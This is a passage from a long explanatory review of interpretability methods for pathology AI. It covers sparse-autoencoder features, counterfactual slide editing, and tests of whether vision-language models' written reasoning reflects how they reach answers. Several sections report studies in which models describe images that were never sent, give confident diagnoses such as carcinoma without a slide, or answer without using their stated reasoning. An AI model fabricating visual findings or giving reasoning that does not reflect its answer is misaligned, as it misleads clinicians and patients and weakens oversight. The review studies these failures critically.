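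That is a good argument for building such models, but the named features cannot account for the 26 points of accuracy that came from the unnamed numbers. A pathologist reading the feature scores would not know which diagnoses depended on the unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a model can learn shortcuts through leaked information, but sets the issue aside because all deep networks have it. It is a central concern for pathology slides, because 500 unnamed numbers could easily encode which hospital a slide came from. A developer could reduce the problem by reporting how much of the output came from the unnamed numbers in each case.

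### Splitting a tile's numbers into features

Another approach begins with a foundation model that already exists. UNI2-h, a successor to UNI, describes a tile with 1,536 unlabelled numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list, x, as a longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from z:

z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = W′z + b′

In the basic version, training chooses W, W′, b and b′ to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The squared difference keeps the rebuilt list close to the original, while the sum penalises every entry that is not zero. Because the network has to describe each tile with few entries, an entry often represents something that recurs across tiles, such as muscle fibres. Researchers call these entries features too.

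The features have no names after training, and a feature may not correspond to one thing a pathologist would recognise. Usually someone names a feature by looking at the tiles on which it is strongest and deciding what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to name the features instead. That study recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance with 10 features, few enough for a person to check one by one.

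*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) takes its feature names from pathologists. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on prostate biopsies, then continued training it on the outlines that Mittmann and colleagues had collected. This linked 69 of the features to six kinds of tissue structure. A separate network grades the tissue from all 2,048 features, so the grade can also depend on unnamed features. To measure how much it depends on the named ones, the researchers set the named features for one pattern to zero and counted how many regions the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features.

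| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls of that pattern | Change with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The table covers 100 of the 506 test slides. Across all 506, removing the named features for pattern 4 cut the network's pattern 4 calls by 48.7%. A map of cribriform glands shown to a pathologist next to a pattern 4 region would therefore often highlight features that the network did not need for that call.

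The random sets had as many features as the named sets and were active about as often, but their activity may have been weaker. The 69 named features make up 3.4% of the list and carry about 42% of the total activity in tumour tissue, so removing them takes away much more of the network's input. This could explain part of the gap in the table, but it is less likely to explain why removing the features for well-formed glands raised the number of pattern 4 calls by 52%. One would expect this increase if the network treated well-formed glands as evidence for a lower pattern.

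Some of the feature names are also unreliable. All 16 features for well-formed glands responded more to those glands than to any other structure, but only one of the five comedonecrosis features responded most to comedonecrosis. Removing those five cut pattern 5 calls by 65%, but most of them also belong to the set for cords of cells, so the drop does not show which structure the network relied on.

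Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore repeated the naming seven times, three of them with newly trained autoencoders. The combined maps were almost equally accurate every time for five of the six structures, but the AUROC for the sixth, comedonecrosis, varied from 0.72 to 0.86.

### Finding words for an existing classifier

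The methods above need outlines from pathologists or changes to the model. Bajger, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) instead asked a pathologist to describe what a trained prostate cancer detector had learned (*Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations*). They sorted the detector's internal activity into six clusters and showed the pathologist where each appeared on the slides. One cluster marked small round holes, which are typical of the narrow glands in prostate cancer. Another marked chains of densely packed nuclei.

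A simple formula based on the six clusters matched the detector's output on 98.4% of tiles. About 84% of the tiles were negative, so a formula that always gave "no cancer" would have matched on most of them. Stronger evidence of agreement is that the cluster-based formula also found 93.7% of the tiles that the detector classified as cancer. But the cluster of packed nuclei marked carcinoma on slides with tumours and normal epithelium on slides without them, so its name does not describe the difference between the two.

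Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, automated the naming. Their method, SCOPE, uses a bank of 989 terms from the captions of educational pathology videos. A vision-language model turns both tiles and terms into lists of numbers of the same length. SCOPE then takes the weighted average of a slide's tiles, z, and approximates it as a mixture of a few terms:

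z = t₁c₁ + t₂c₂ + … + r

Here cₖ is the list for term k, tₖ is the amount of that term, and r is what the terms don't capture. The classifier's output is w·z + b, so term k contributes tₖ(w·cₖ). A language model turns the largest contributions across many slides into a short description of each diagnosis.

The researchers compared these descriptions with accounts of the same diseases drawn from the literature and reviewed by a pathologist. An automated judge scored each description from 0 to 1, taking into account both false statements and missing features.

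| How the method chooses terms | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity between each tile and all 989 terms | 0.11 |
| By similarity, keeping the 25 closest terms per tile | 0.31 |
| As a mixture of a few terms for each tile | 0.47 |
| As a mixture of a few terms for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Simple similarity did no better than chance because it activated many related terms at once. Even SCOPE's descriptions were only moderately accurate, although a version of the classifier that used only the terms, without r, had an average AUROC of 0.93. Description scores depended heavily on the vision-language model, falling from 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L to 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, while the classifiers built on each model had AUROCs above 0.86. A poor description may therefore come from the translation into words rather than from the classifier.

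The most common error was naming a feature that does not belong in the organ. For head and neck tumours with HPV, SCOPE correctly mentioned basaloid cells (small, dark cells with little cytoplasm) and dense lymphocytes, but it also described a pattern of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

A high score would not prove that a description is faithful either, because the judge compares it with the medical literature, not with the classifier's behaviour. If a classifier relied on a scanner's tint, a faithful description would mention the tint and score close to zero. SCOPE could not produce that description, because its developers removed terms that do not describe tissue structure. It would still output tissue terms, and part of the tint's influence would be hidden in r. Lazard and colleagues sensibly present the descriptions as hypotheses for experts to test.

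### Showing the difference in a picture

Explaining a classifier with pictures doesn't require choosing words in advance. One method starts with random noise and adjusts it to maximize the classifier's score for one type of tissue. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) showed such images to four pathologists. The pathologists' agreement about the tissue fell from 0.75 for real images to 0.31 for generated ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

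Counterfactual images are easier to interpret because they start from real tissue and change it only as far as needed to alter the result. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, which represents a tile as 512 numbers and shifts them in the direction that raises the classifier's score for another diagnosis. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then produces the altered tile from the shifted numbers and a noise pattern computed from the original tile. The noise pattern helps preserve details unrelated to the change.

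In one test, three pathologists and a trainee compared 30 pairs of colon images. When MoPaDi changed normal tissue into tumour, the images lost mucus-producing goblet cells and gained abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth. These changes are reasonable signs of cancer. But the reviewers chose from a prepared checklist of expected features, so the test was unlikely to reveal others.

MoPaDi can also help to separate the effect of colour from that of cells, which removing tiles cannot do. For each pair of original and counterfactual images, the researchers make one hybrid with the original cells and the new stain, and another with the new cells and the original stain. In an invented example, the classifier's score is 0 for the original, 3 for the counterfactual, 0.5 for the hybrid with only the new stain and 2 for the hybrid with only the new cells. The new stain adds 0.5 with the original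 cells and 1 with the new cells, an average of 0.75. The new cells add 2 with the original stain and 2.5 with the new stain, an average of 2.25. The two averages add up to the full change of 3.

For a classifier of microsatellite instability in bowel cancer, Žigutytė and colleagues found that most of the change came from the cells rather than the stain. They treat this split as approximate because the stain-transfer software does not separate the two perfectly. They also stress that the images explain the classifier, not the disease. A classifier that had confused instability with tumour grade would also produce realistic cell changes and pass this test.

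### Changing the tissue on a whole slide

MoPaDi edits single tiles, but the evidence for a slide's diagnosis may be spread over thousands. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole slides. It uses a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, trained on 141 million tiles from 32 types of cancer.

1. **Choose a feature.** To change a slide from normal to tumour, SCALE compares each feature's average strength in the two groups of training slides, counting tiles by their attention weights. It picks the feature that is most characteristic of tumour. The ten tiles with the strongest response to it serve as examples, and the average of their complete feature lists becomes the target, p.
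2. **Edit the tile's numbers.** Starting with the tiles that have the highest attention weights, SCALE moves each tile's feature list z towards the target, using z′ = z + 0.9(p − z). It converts z′ back into the foundation model's numbers and mixes 10% of the result with 90% of the original.
3. **Generate new tissue.** A diffusion model draws tissue from the altered numbers. It works in overlapping windows, each of which includes tissue that it has already redrawn, so that neighbouring areas fit together.
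4. **Run the classifier again.** The same foundation model processes the new tissue, and the same classifier returns a new probability.

The researchers applied nine such changes to 134 slides. The amount of tissue they had to edit differed greatly.

| Intended change | Tissue edited | Probability of the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, pattern 4 to pattern 5 | About 1% | Above 0.9 |
| Colon, normal to tumour | About 6% | Close to 1 |
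| Kidney, normal to tumour | About 25% | Close to 1 |
| Breast, normal to tumour | 25% | About 0.9 |
| Lung, normal to tumour | 25% | About 0.9 |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | Close to 1 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 50% | About 0.5 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | About 0.7 |

A small percentage does not necessarily mean that the classifier is fragile. SCALE edits the tiles with the highest attention weights first, and 1% of the tissue may hold much of the total weight. A small area of pattern 5 also matters to a pathologist. In the last row, even editing every tile left the result uncertain, which suggests that the HPV classifier relies on more than the one feature SCALE selected.

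Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had produced each image. Two of them assessed each case, giving 60 assessments for each question. In 55 of the 60 (91.7%), the reviewer found SCALE's image more realistic than both alternatives. In 58 (96.7%), the reviewer thought the edited image fitted the intended class better than the original did.

The 91.7% comes from comparing SCALE with two simplified versions of itself. One changed a single feature of the autoencoder, which often damaged the image, and the other generated each window separately, which left visible seams. SCALE's images can beat both without looking like real tissue. The 96.7% also comes from an easy comparison, because the original image came from the opposite class. For example, an edited image only needed to look more like pattern 5 than a region with no pattern 5 did.

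Neither figure shows what the classifier responded to, because the pathologists judged only the pictures. The evidence about the classifier is the change in its probability, but an edit can alter more than the feature it is meant to add. The target p averages every feature of the ten example tiles, so the edit may also add anything else those tiles share, such as a stain. Qin and colleagues report that correcting for colour made no meaningful difference, which makes the stain a less likely cause of the change in probability.

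The generator could also leave faint traces that affect the classifier. A trace common to all generated tissue would always push the HPV classifier in the same direction, but SCALE moved it in both. Such a trace cannot explain the whole effect, though it might partly explain why one direction worked so much better. A useful further test would be to edit the same tiles just as strongly towards an unrelated feature and check that the diagnosis stayed the same.

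If adding crowded, irregular glands makes a classifier report colon cancer, those glands are enough to change its answer. But the classifier may still use other evidence when it diagnoses real tumours.

### Testing an explanation by its predictions

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) treats heatmaps and similar outputs as measurements. It defines an explanation as a written hypothesis about what a model does, which must predict the model's output on images it applies to. The paper's example is a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. One hypothesis is that the classifier separates meadows from deserts instead. If so, it will call a cow in a desert a camel, which anyone can check with a photograph.

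They applied the idea to a published model that predicts the risk from bowel cancer. Its developers' analyses suggested that the model gives higher scores to poorly differentiated tumour (tumour that no longer looks much like normal tissue) and to tumour that invades fat, and lower scores to well-differentiated tissue and organised immune cells. This explanation is in line with earlier research.

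To test these claims, the researchers built a slide viewer that runs the model on any tile the user selects. They looked for places where shifting the tile slightly would bring a new feature into view, then compared the model's scores for three overlapping tiles. The results consistently supported the claim about fat. In one example, the score rose from 6 to 11 as fat cells among the tumour came into view.

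Two other claims failed. Including healthy glands raised the risk score, although the explanation implied it would fall, and the researchers often found very high scores for glands elsewhere. Including lymphocytes raised the score in one region, but many other regions with lymphocytes had low scores. A single example is not conclusive, because shifting a tile to include tissue at one edge removes tissue at the other. The evidence on glands is stronger because the result was repeated.

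The researchers also wanted to score an explanation as a whole. They selected 132 tiles from 15 slides and had GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, describe each one. They then gave GPT-4o its own description and an explanation of the risk model, and had it predict whether the risk model's score would be high or low. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for all the tiles and for two smaller groups with more extreme risk scores.

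| Explanation | All 132 tiles | 81 tiles | 29 most extreme tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lymphocytes raise the score and tumour lowers it | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises the score and lymphocytes lower it | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The test clearly rejected the reversed explanation. It separated the nonsense about camels from the serious explanations less clearly, since 0.55 and 0.62 differ by only 0.07 and each has an uncertainty of about 0.05. The gap was wider on the extreme tiles, but there were only 29 of them.

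The test could not distinguish the crude explanation from the detailed one, even though the detailed one makes many more claims and the slide viewer had contradicted two of them. One reason is that the two often make the same prediction. For example, both predict a high score for tumour cells among fat, because tumour is present. GPT-4o also chose only between high and low scores, and it may have missed details in the images. Schirris and colleagues expect more capable models to miss fewer details.

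To choose between the crude explanation and the detailed one, a researcher needs tiles for which they predict different scores. For well-differentiated tumour without lymphocytes, for example, the crude explanation predicts a high score and the detailed one predicts a lower score. On tiles where both predict the same score, even a better reader could not tell which explanation is right.

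## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer

Schirris and colleagues tested explanations that researchers had written after studying a model from outside, but a vision-language model can also write its own explanations. Given a prostate biopsy, it might write that the glands are cribriform and that the tumour is therefore Gleason pattern 4. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its written reasoning, or chain of thought.

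A pathologist can check a model's written reasoning against the slide, as they would a colleague's. But the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may not have based its description of the slide on the image, which researchers test by removing or swapping the image. It may also not have based its answer on that description, which they test by editing the text while leaving the image unchanged.

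### Describing slides that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and gave them to models without the images. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. One question was what type of tissue a histology slide showed. GPT-5 answered that it was kidney, recognisable by its glomeruli (the kidney's filtering units). Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described branching fibres and striations. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that there was no slide.

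The Stanford team calls such an answer a mirage if it describes visual features without expressing any doubt. GPT-5 judged the answers, and those that neither mentioned a missing image nor showed uncertainty counted as mirages. The team tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

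The companies' own chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces that other software uses. Adding a line stating that the message had one attachment removed this advantage. Hospital software could easily add such a line even when the upload failed.

To find out which diagnoses appear in mirages, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, including a pathology slide, 200 times each, with a prompt stating that there was one attachment. Some replies were "normal" or contained no diagnosis, but diseases were more common overall and included carcinoma, melanoma and a heart attack needing immediate treatment. Disease is not an absurd guess for a pathology slide, because people usually have a biopsy when a doctor already suspects disease. But a patient whose slide failed to load could receive a cancer diagnosis from a model that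 never received the slide. The experiment covered one model and a misleading prompt, so it does not show how often this would happen in practice.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 14 models, some of them newer, in *Detect Before You Leap*. Their questions came from ten collections, including PathVQA, a widely used set of questions about pathology images. They sent each question with the right image, another image from the same collection, an image from a different collection, or a black rectangle. A model should refuse in all but the first case, so three quarters of the inputs called for a refusal. The published rates count the inputs a model answered when it should have refused as a share of all inputs, so they cannot exceed 75%. The table converts them to shares of the inputs that called for a refusal.

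| Model | Answered when it should have refused | Same, when first asked to classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The last column shows results when the prompt included an instruction to state whether the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank. This greatly helped the strongest models, but several weaker ones still answered about 80% or more of the unsuitable inputs. These rates are not directly comparable with the Stanford ones, because most of the unsuitable inputs did contain a real image.

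Training can also teach models to refuse. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that its method reduced mirage rates from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The trained models no longer gave mirages for blank images, but they sometimes accepted a wrong image from the right field or refused a valid one.

### How much accuracy survives without the image

A model that describes missing images might still use an image when it has one. To estimate how much the image contributes, Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when they had no images.

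The ratio exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would still keep 67% of its accuracy. The next table allows a fairer comparison. Its first four rows come from *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

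| Model | Questions | With image | Without image | Simple guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Five pathology benchmarks | 68.1% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Five pathology benchmarks | 76.0% | 53.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | PathVQA only | 71.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PathVQA only | 77.5% | 59.7% | 50.0% |
| SlideChat | Whole-slide questions from TCGA | 74.8% | 74.4% | 40.7% |

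Without images, GPT-5.4 kept 69% of its raw accuracy on the five benchmarks. But its lead over guessing fell from 35.9 points to 14.7, so it kept only 41% of that lead. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same correction for guessing lowers the share kept from 70% to 49%. On PathVQA, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance without images, so its 71.1% accuracy with them must depend a good deal on the images.

SlideChat, which answers questions about whole-slide images, does much worse. Removing the slide hardly changed its score, even for questions about grade and stage, and substituting another slide hardly changed it either. Without the slide, the language model SlideChat is built on scored only 43.5%, 31 points lower than SlideChat. That difference must therefore come from patterns SlideChat learned from its training questions, which cover the same collection of patients as the test questions. When the researchers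 replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat did worse than a program that always picks the most common letter.

A model can outscore doctors on questions about medical images without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, so the result is little evidence of medical skill. But it shows that neither a high score nor a convincing explanation is evidence that a model used the image.

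Discarding questions that models can answer without images can make a benchmark score misleading. Asadi and colleagues discarded every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On the 240 that remained, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% before filtering. Random guessing among five options would score about 20%, so the filtered score cannot be a fair measure of GPT-5.1's visual ability. The filter removes questions that are easy or were guessed correctly, and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer.

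When tested without images, GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories if it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess than if the prompt implied that an image was present. Benchmark designers who screen questions by telling models to guess may therefore miss some that models can answer from the text alone.

Specialist training can increase a model's accuracy without making it rely more on images. On one benchmark, Patho-R1, a pathology model built on the general model Qwen2.5-VL, scored 11.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL with images and 17.3 points higher without them. The improvement from including images therefore fell from 21.1 points to 15.3. But on a filtered set of questions, two of four pathology models gained more from images than the models they were built on.

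Larger models may also be able to rely more on text. In tests reported in *PathoJev* (2026), removing the image lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PathVQA from 94.6% to 62.1%, but lowered the 27-billion-parameter version's accuracy only from 95.1% to 86.2%.

### Blank images and other patients' slides

Swapping a question's image for another one tests whether a model uses that particular image, rather than just the presence of tissue. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100 PathVQA questions and asked each question with the correct image, a grey square, and an image from another question.

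| Version | Correct image | Grey square | Another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 62% | 48% | 62% |
| Trained on medical text | 56% | 52% | 65% |
| Trained on medical images and text | 60% | 48% | 56% |

The version trained on text did better with the wrong images than with the right ones. But with only 100 questions, none of the differences between right and wrong images was statistically significant. The results are consistent with either no use of the specific image or a modest benefit from it.

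Zafar and colleagues found that, across PathVQA and three other medical collections, the written reasoning in 68 to 74% of responses included a visual observation that was not in the question. In 38 to 43% of all responses, the model made such an observation but gave the same answer when it received a different image. They call this hallucinated visual reasoning, but the term is too strong for some of these cases. If the question is whether a tumour is present and both images contain one, a model that examines each image carefully should answer "yes" both times.

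The same difficulty affects the refusal tests. A model asked for a Gleason pattern can receive the wrong patient's prostate biopsy and describe that biopsy correctly. Miah and colleagues would count this description as a mirage, although the fault is a sample mix-up that the model may be unable to detect. Their similarity score, which compares an image with a question, did no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's.

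A better swap uses an image with a different correct answer. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes replacing a whole-slide image with one from another patient who has the same type of cancer but the opposite finding, as recorded in that patient's pathology report. For example, a question about metastasis could be asked first with a positive slide and then with a negative one. If the model relies on the slide rather than the question's wording, its answer should change. The method also avoids artificial tissue, which could affect the model in other ways.

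In a related test, *PathoJev* applies the same statement to a pair of slides from the same cancer project. The statement is true of one slide and false of the other, so its wording cannot reveal the answer. The AUROC within these pairs was about 0.73 for both PathoJev models and 0.51 for a control that received only text. The models must therefore have obtained some evidence from the slides, although 0.73 is far lower than one might expect from their PathVQA scores of about 95%.

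### Changing one detail in the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may describe a slide accurately and still have no effect on its answer. A model could answer "cancer" because of a scanner's tint and then write a correct description of the glands. To test whether reasoning affects answers, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning of text-only language models, or cut it short, and checked whether the answers changed. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, adapted the idea to medical images in a procedure called CoT-Mediate.

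1. **Collect the reasoning.** The model receives an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and answer. Suppose it writes that the heart appears enlarged and answers "yes" to whether the heart is enlarged.
2. **Edit one clinical detail.** Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, changes a single fact, such as "enlarged" to "normal in size". It also states which answer the edited text implies, in this case "no".
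3. **Select usable cases.** A case is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the answer the model gives with its original reasoning.
4. **Return the edited text.** The model receives the same image and question along with the edited reasoning, and answers again.

The result is the mediation faithfulness score:

MFS = N_FM / N_elig

N_elig is the number of eligible cases, and N_FM is the number in which the model gave the answer implied by the edited text. If it gave the implied answer in 60 of 100 eligible cases, the score would be 60%. Other changes of answer don't count because an answer could change at random.

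The researchers gave the edited text back to the model in two ways. In one, they put it in the prompt as outside evidence and told the model to trust it. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally be and had the model continue from there to the answer. They tested two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD, a collection of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The scores below cover questions with a fixed choice of answers.

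| Model and type of edit | As outside evidence | As the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, all edits | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-Med, finding present or absent | 42.4% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-Med, left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| MedGemma, all edits | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| MedGemma, finding present or absent | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| MedGemma, left or right | 26.3% | 47.4% |

LLaVA-Med appears mostly unfaithful or mostly faithful depending on where the edited reasoning is placed. Rewording the reasoning without changing a clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the scores reflect the edited facts. Bhowal and Mahanta consider the second method the stronger test because the model cannot treat the text as someone else's claim. Presenting the text in the prompt as "your own earlier finding" was not equivalent to this method, and LLaVA-Med then gave the implied answer in only 16.0% of cases.

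When the text was presented as outside evidence, both models followed edits that swapped left and right less often than edits to any other clinical detail. This is worrying because confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong side. When the text was presented as the model's own, LLaVA-Med still followed left-right edits least often, but MedGemma followed edits to density and location even less often. The left-right scores are based on only 29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

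The scores for the other edits may overstate how faithful the models' reasoning is. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, and more than half of its eligible edits concerned whether a finding was present. If the reasoning states that the heart is normal in size, answering "no" to whether it is enlarged takes little more than reading comprehension. A pathologist's argument from several features to a diagnosis would be a harder test. Both models also worked only with radiological images, so the scores may not carry over to tissue slides.

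### An answer can follow the text and ignore the slide

CoT-Mediate tests only the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. Suppose a prostate slide fails to load, but a model writes that the slide shows cribriform glands and answers "pattern 4". If someone edits "cribriform" to "separate, well-formed", the model may change its answer to pattern 3. The model would then score perfectly on this case, although neither answer was based on the slide.

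A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a model that examines the scan should reject edited text that contradicts it, such as a statement that there is no mass when the scan plainly shows one. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the image with a grey one, the edited text changed 68.3% of MedGemma's answers, up from 55.9% with the real image. For LLaVA-Med, the figure rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%. The real images apparently helped MedGemma reject some false text, which lowered its mediation score.

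A high score also does not prove that the text produced the original answer. A model may settle on an answer while processing the image and then write reasons to fit it. If an experimenter replaces those reasons with opposite ones, the new text may still override the earlier choice. The edit therefore shows only that text can determine the answer, and does not establish that the original text did. To trace the whole route from tissue to diagnosis, an experimenter would have to show that changing the slide changes the description in the expected way and that changing the description changes the answer.

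Another way to test written reasoning is to give the model a hint and see whether its reasoning mentions it. Bhowal and Mahanta describe a study in which Moll and colleagues gave models a chest X-ray along with a fake radiologist's opinion or a leaked answer. If a leaked answer changes the diagnosis but the reasoning mentions only the lungs, the reasoning has left out a cause of the diagnosis. In the study, hints in text changed the explanations more than hints in the image did, and accurate models did not necessarily give better explanations.

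### Written steps can spread an early mistake

Asking a model to reason step by step tends to make its answers about medical images less accurate, though it often improves answers to mathematics and science questions. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared short direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in seven models on five medical benchmarks. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. On PathVQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 69.9% to 66.5%, and Hulu-Med, a medical model, fell from 67.1% to 43.8%. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, where accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

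Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to perception. Unlike a model that answers directly, one that reasons in writing first has to put the image into words, and each later step depends partly on those words. If it describes a crowded benign gland as cribriform, the later steps may lead logically to the wrong grade.

Several experiments support this account. Blurring or removing the images hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones. The step-by-step answers therefore depended more on the images, while the direct answers held up partly because the models could use the wording of the question instead. Although written reasoning was less accurate, its greater dependence on the images is a point in its favour for someone who wants a diagnosis based on tissue.

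The researchers then gave the models the location of the relevant region and an expert-level description of each image in SLAKE, a collection of radiology questions. Qwen3-VL's step-by-step accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5%, slightly above the 84.4% for direct answers with the same help. But the description may sometimes have contained the answer, which would raise accuracy without improving perception. Hulu-Med's step-by-step accuracy remained well below that of its direct answers, at 77.9% compared with 88.5%. A model trained mainly to give short answers might do badly at long ones for reasons unrelated to perception.

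### Tying each step to a marked region

If weak descriptions are the problem, it may help to make the model mark the tissue that each description refers to. A reader could then check the marked region instead of searching the whole image. For this purpose, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, built a dataset of about 12,000 brain MRI slices from 64 people with and without dementia. Doctors drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what they saw and graded the changes on standard scales. A model trained on this dataset writes the coordinates of a box, a description, a grade and a diagnosis, in that order.

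Training on the full sequence improved the diagnoses of ExGra-Med, one of the medical models tested. The researchers also trained it without boxes and with boxes taken from other images.

| Training material | Accuracy of diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 49.4% |
| Description, grade and diagnosis, without boxes | 44.4% |
| Full sequence, with boxes from other images | 55.4% |
| Full sequence, with the correct boxes | 60.4% |

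Adding boxes from the wrong images raised accuracy by 11 points, and using the correct boxes added only 5 more. Most of the benefit therefore did not require the doctors' box for that image, possibly because brains look much alike on MRI and a box from another scan may still fall near the right structure. A box from another patient would be much less useful on a pathology slide, where a tumour can be anywhere.

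Le-Duc and colleagues also gave the trained model some of the correct steps and let it complete the rest. Its accuracy rose by only about 2 points when they gave it the doctors' boxes, but reached 99% when they added the doctors' descriptions. The diagnosis followed the description almost perfectly, but giving the model the right location did little to help it write the right description. Drawing the region on the image gave 73% accuracy, compared with 62% for giving its coordinates as text.

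A box next to a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence came from the boxed region. The model's boxes were also inaccurate. On average, their overlap with the doctors' boxes was only 25% of the combined area. Le-Duc and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning often matches the marked evidence only loosely. They added a training rule that pulls the model's internal representation of the description towards that of the marked region, which raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%. The test images came from only nine people, so a gain of that size could easily disappear in a larger group.

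## Predicting the diagnosis and modelling the reasoning behind it

A vision-language model may reach its answer without using the reasoning it writes. This could not happen in some older medical programs, because they computed their answers by carrying out the steps they gave as their reasoning.

A predictive model maps a slide to a label or probability. Training adjusts it until its outputs match the labels, but its internal steps don't have to correspond to steps in a diagnosis. A process model separately represents the diseases under consideration, the findings for and against each, the tests that could distinguish between them, and a rule for when to stop. It computes its answer from these parts, so a reader can inspect or change any of them.

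### Two systems with the same accuracy

Mononucleosis, a benign infection, can look like Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, in a lymph node. Suppose a slide classifier and a process model are both right about 95 of 100 such nodes, and both give one patient a 90% probability of mononucleosis. The process model started from even odds and recorded two findings, each three times as common in mononucleosis as in Hodgkin's disease, which raised the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%.

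| Question | Slide classifier | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| Which findings support this? | Names none, though a heatmap may show a region | Preserved node structure and lymphocytes of many sizes |
| What if a poor stain made the cell sizes misleading? | Someone has to alter the image and run the model again | The odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75% |
| What should the pathologist look at next? | No answer | The finding most likely to change the diagnosis |
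| Why stop here? | It always stops after one pass | No remaining test is worth its cost |

The process model's answers are faithful because they describe its actual calculation, but they may still be wrong. Someone may have misread the cells, or the factor of three may be a bad estimate. The model also cannot account for a sample mix-up unless its designers included that possibility.

### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

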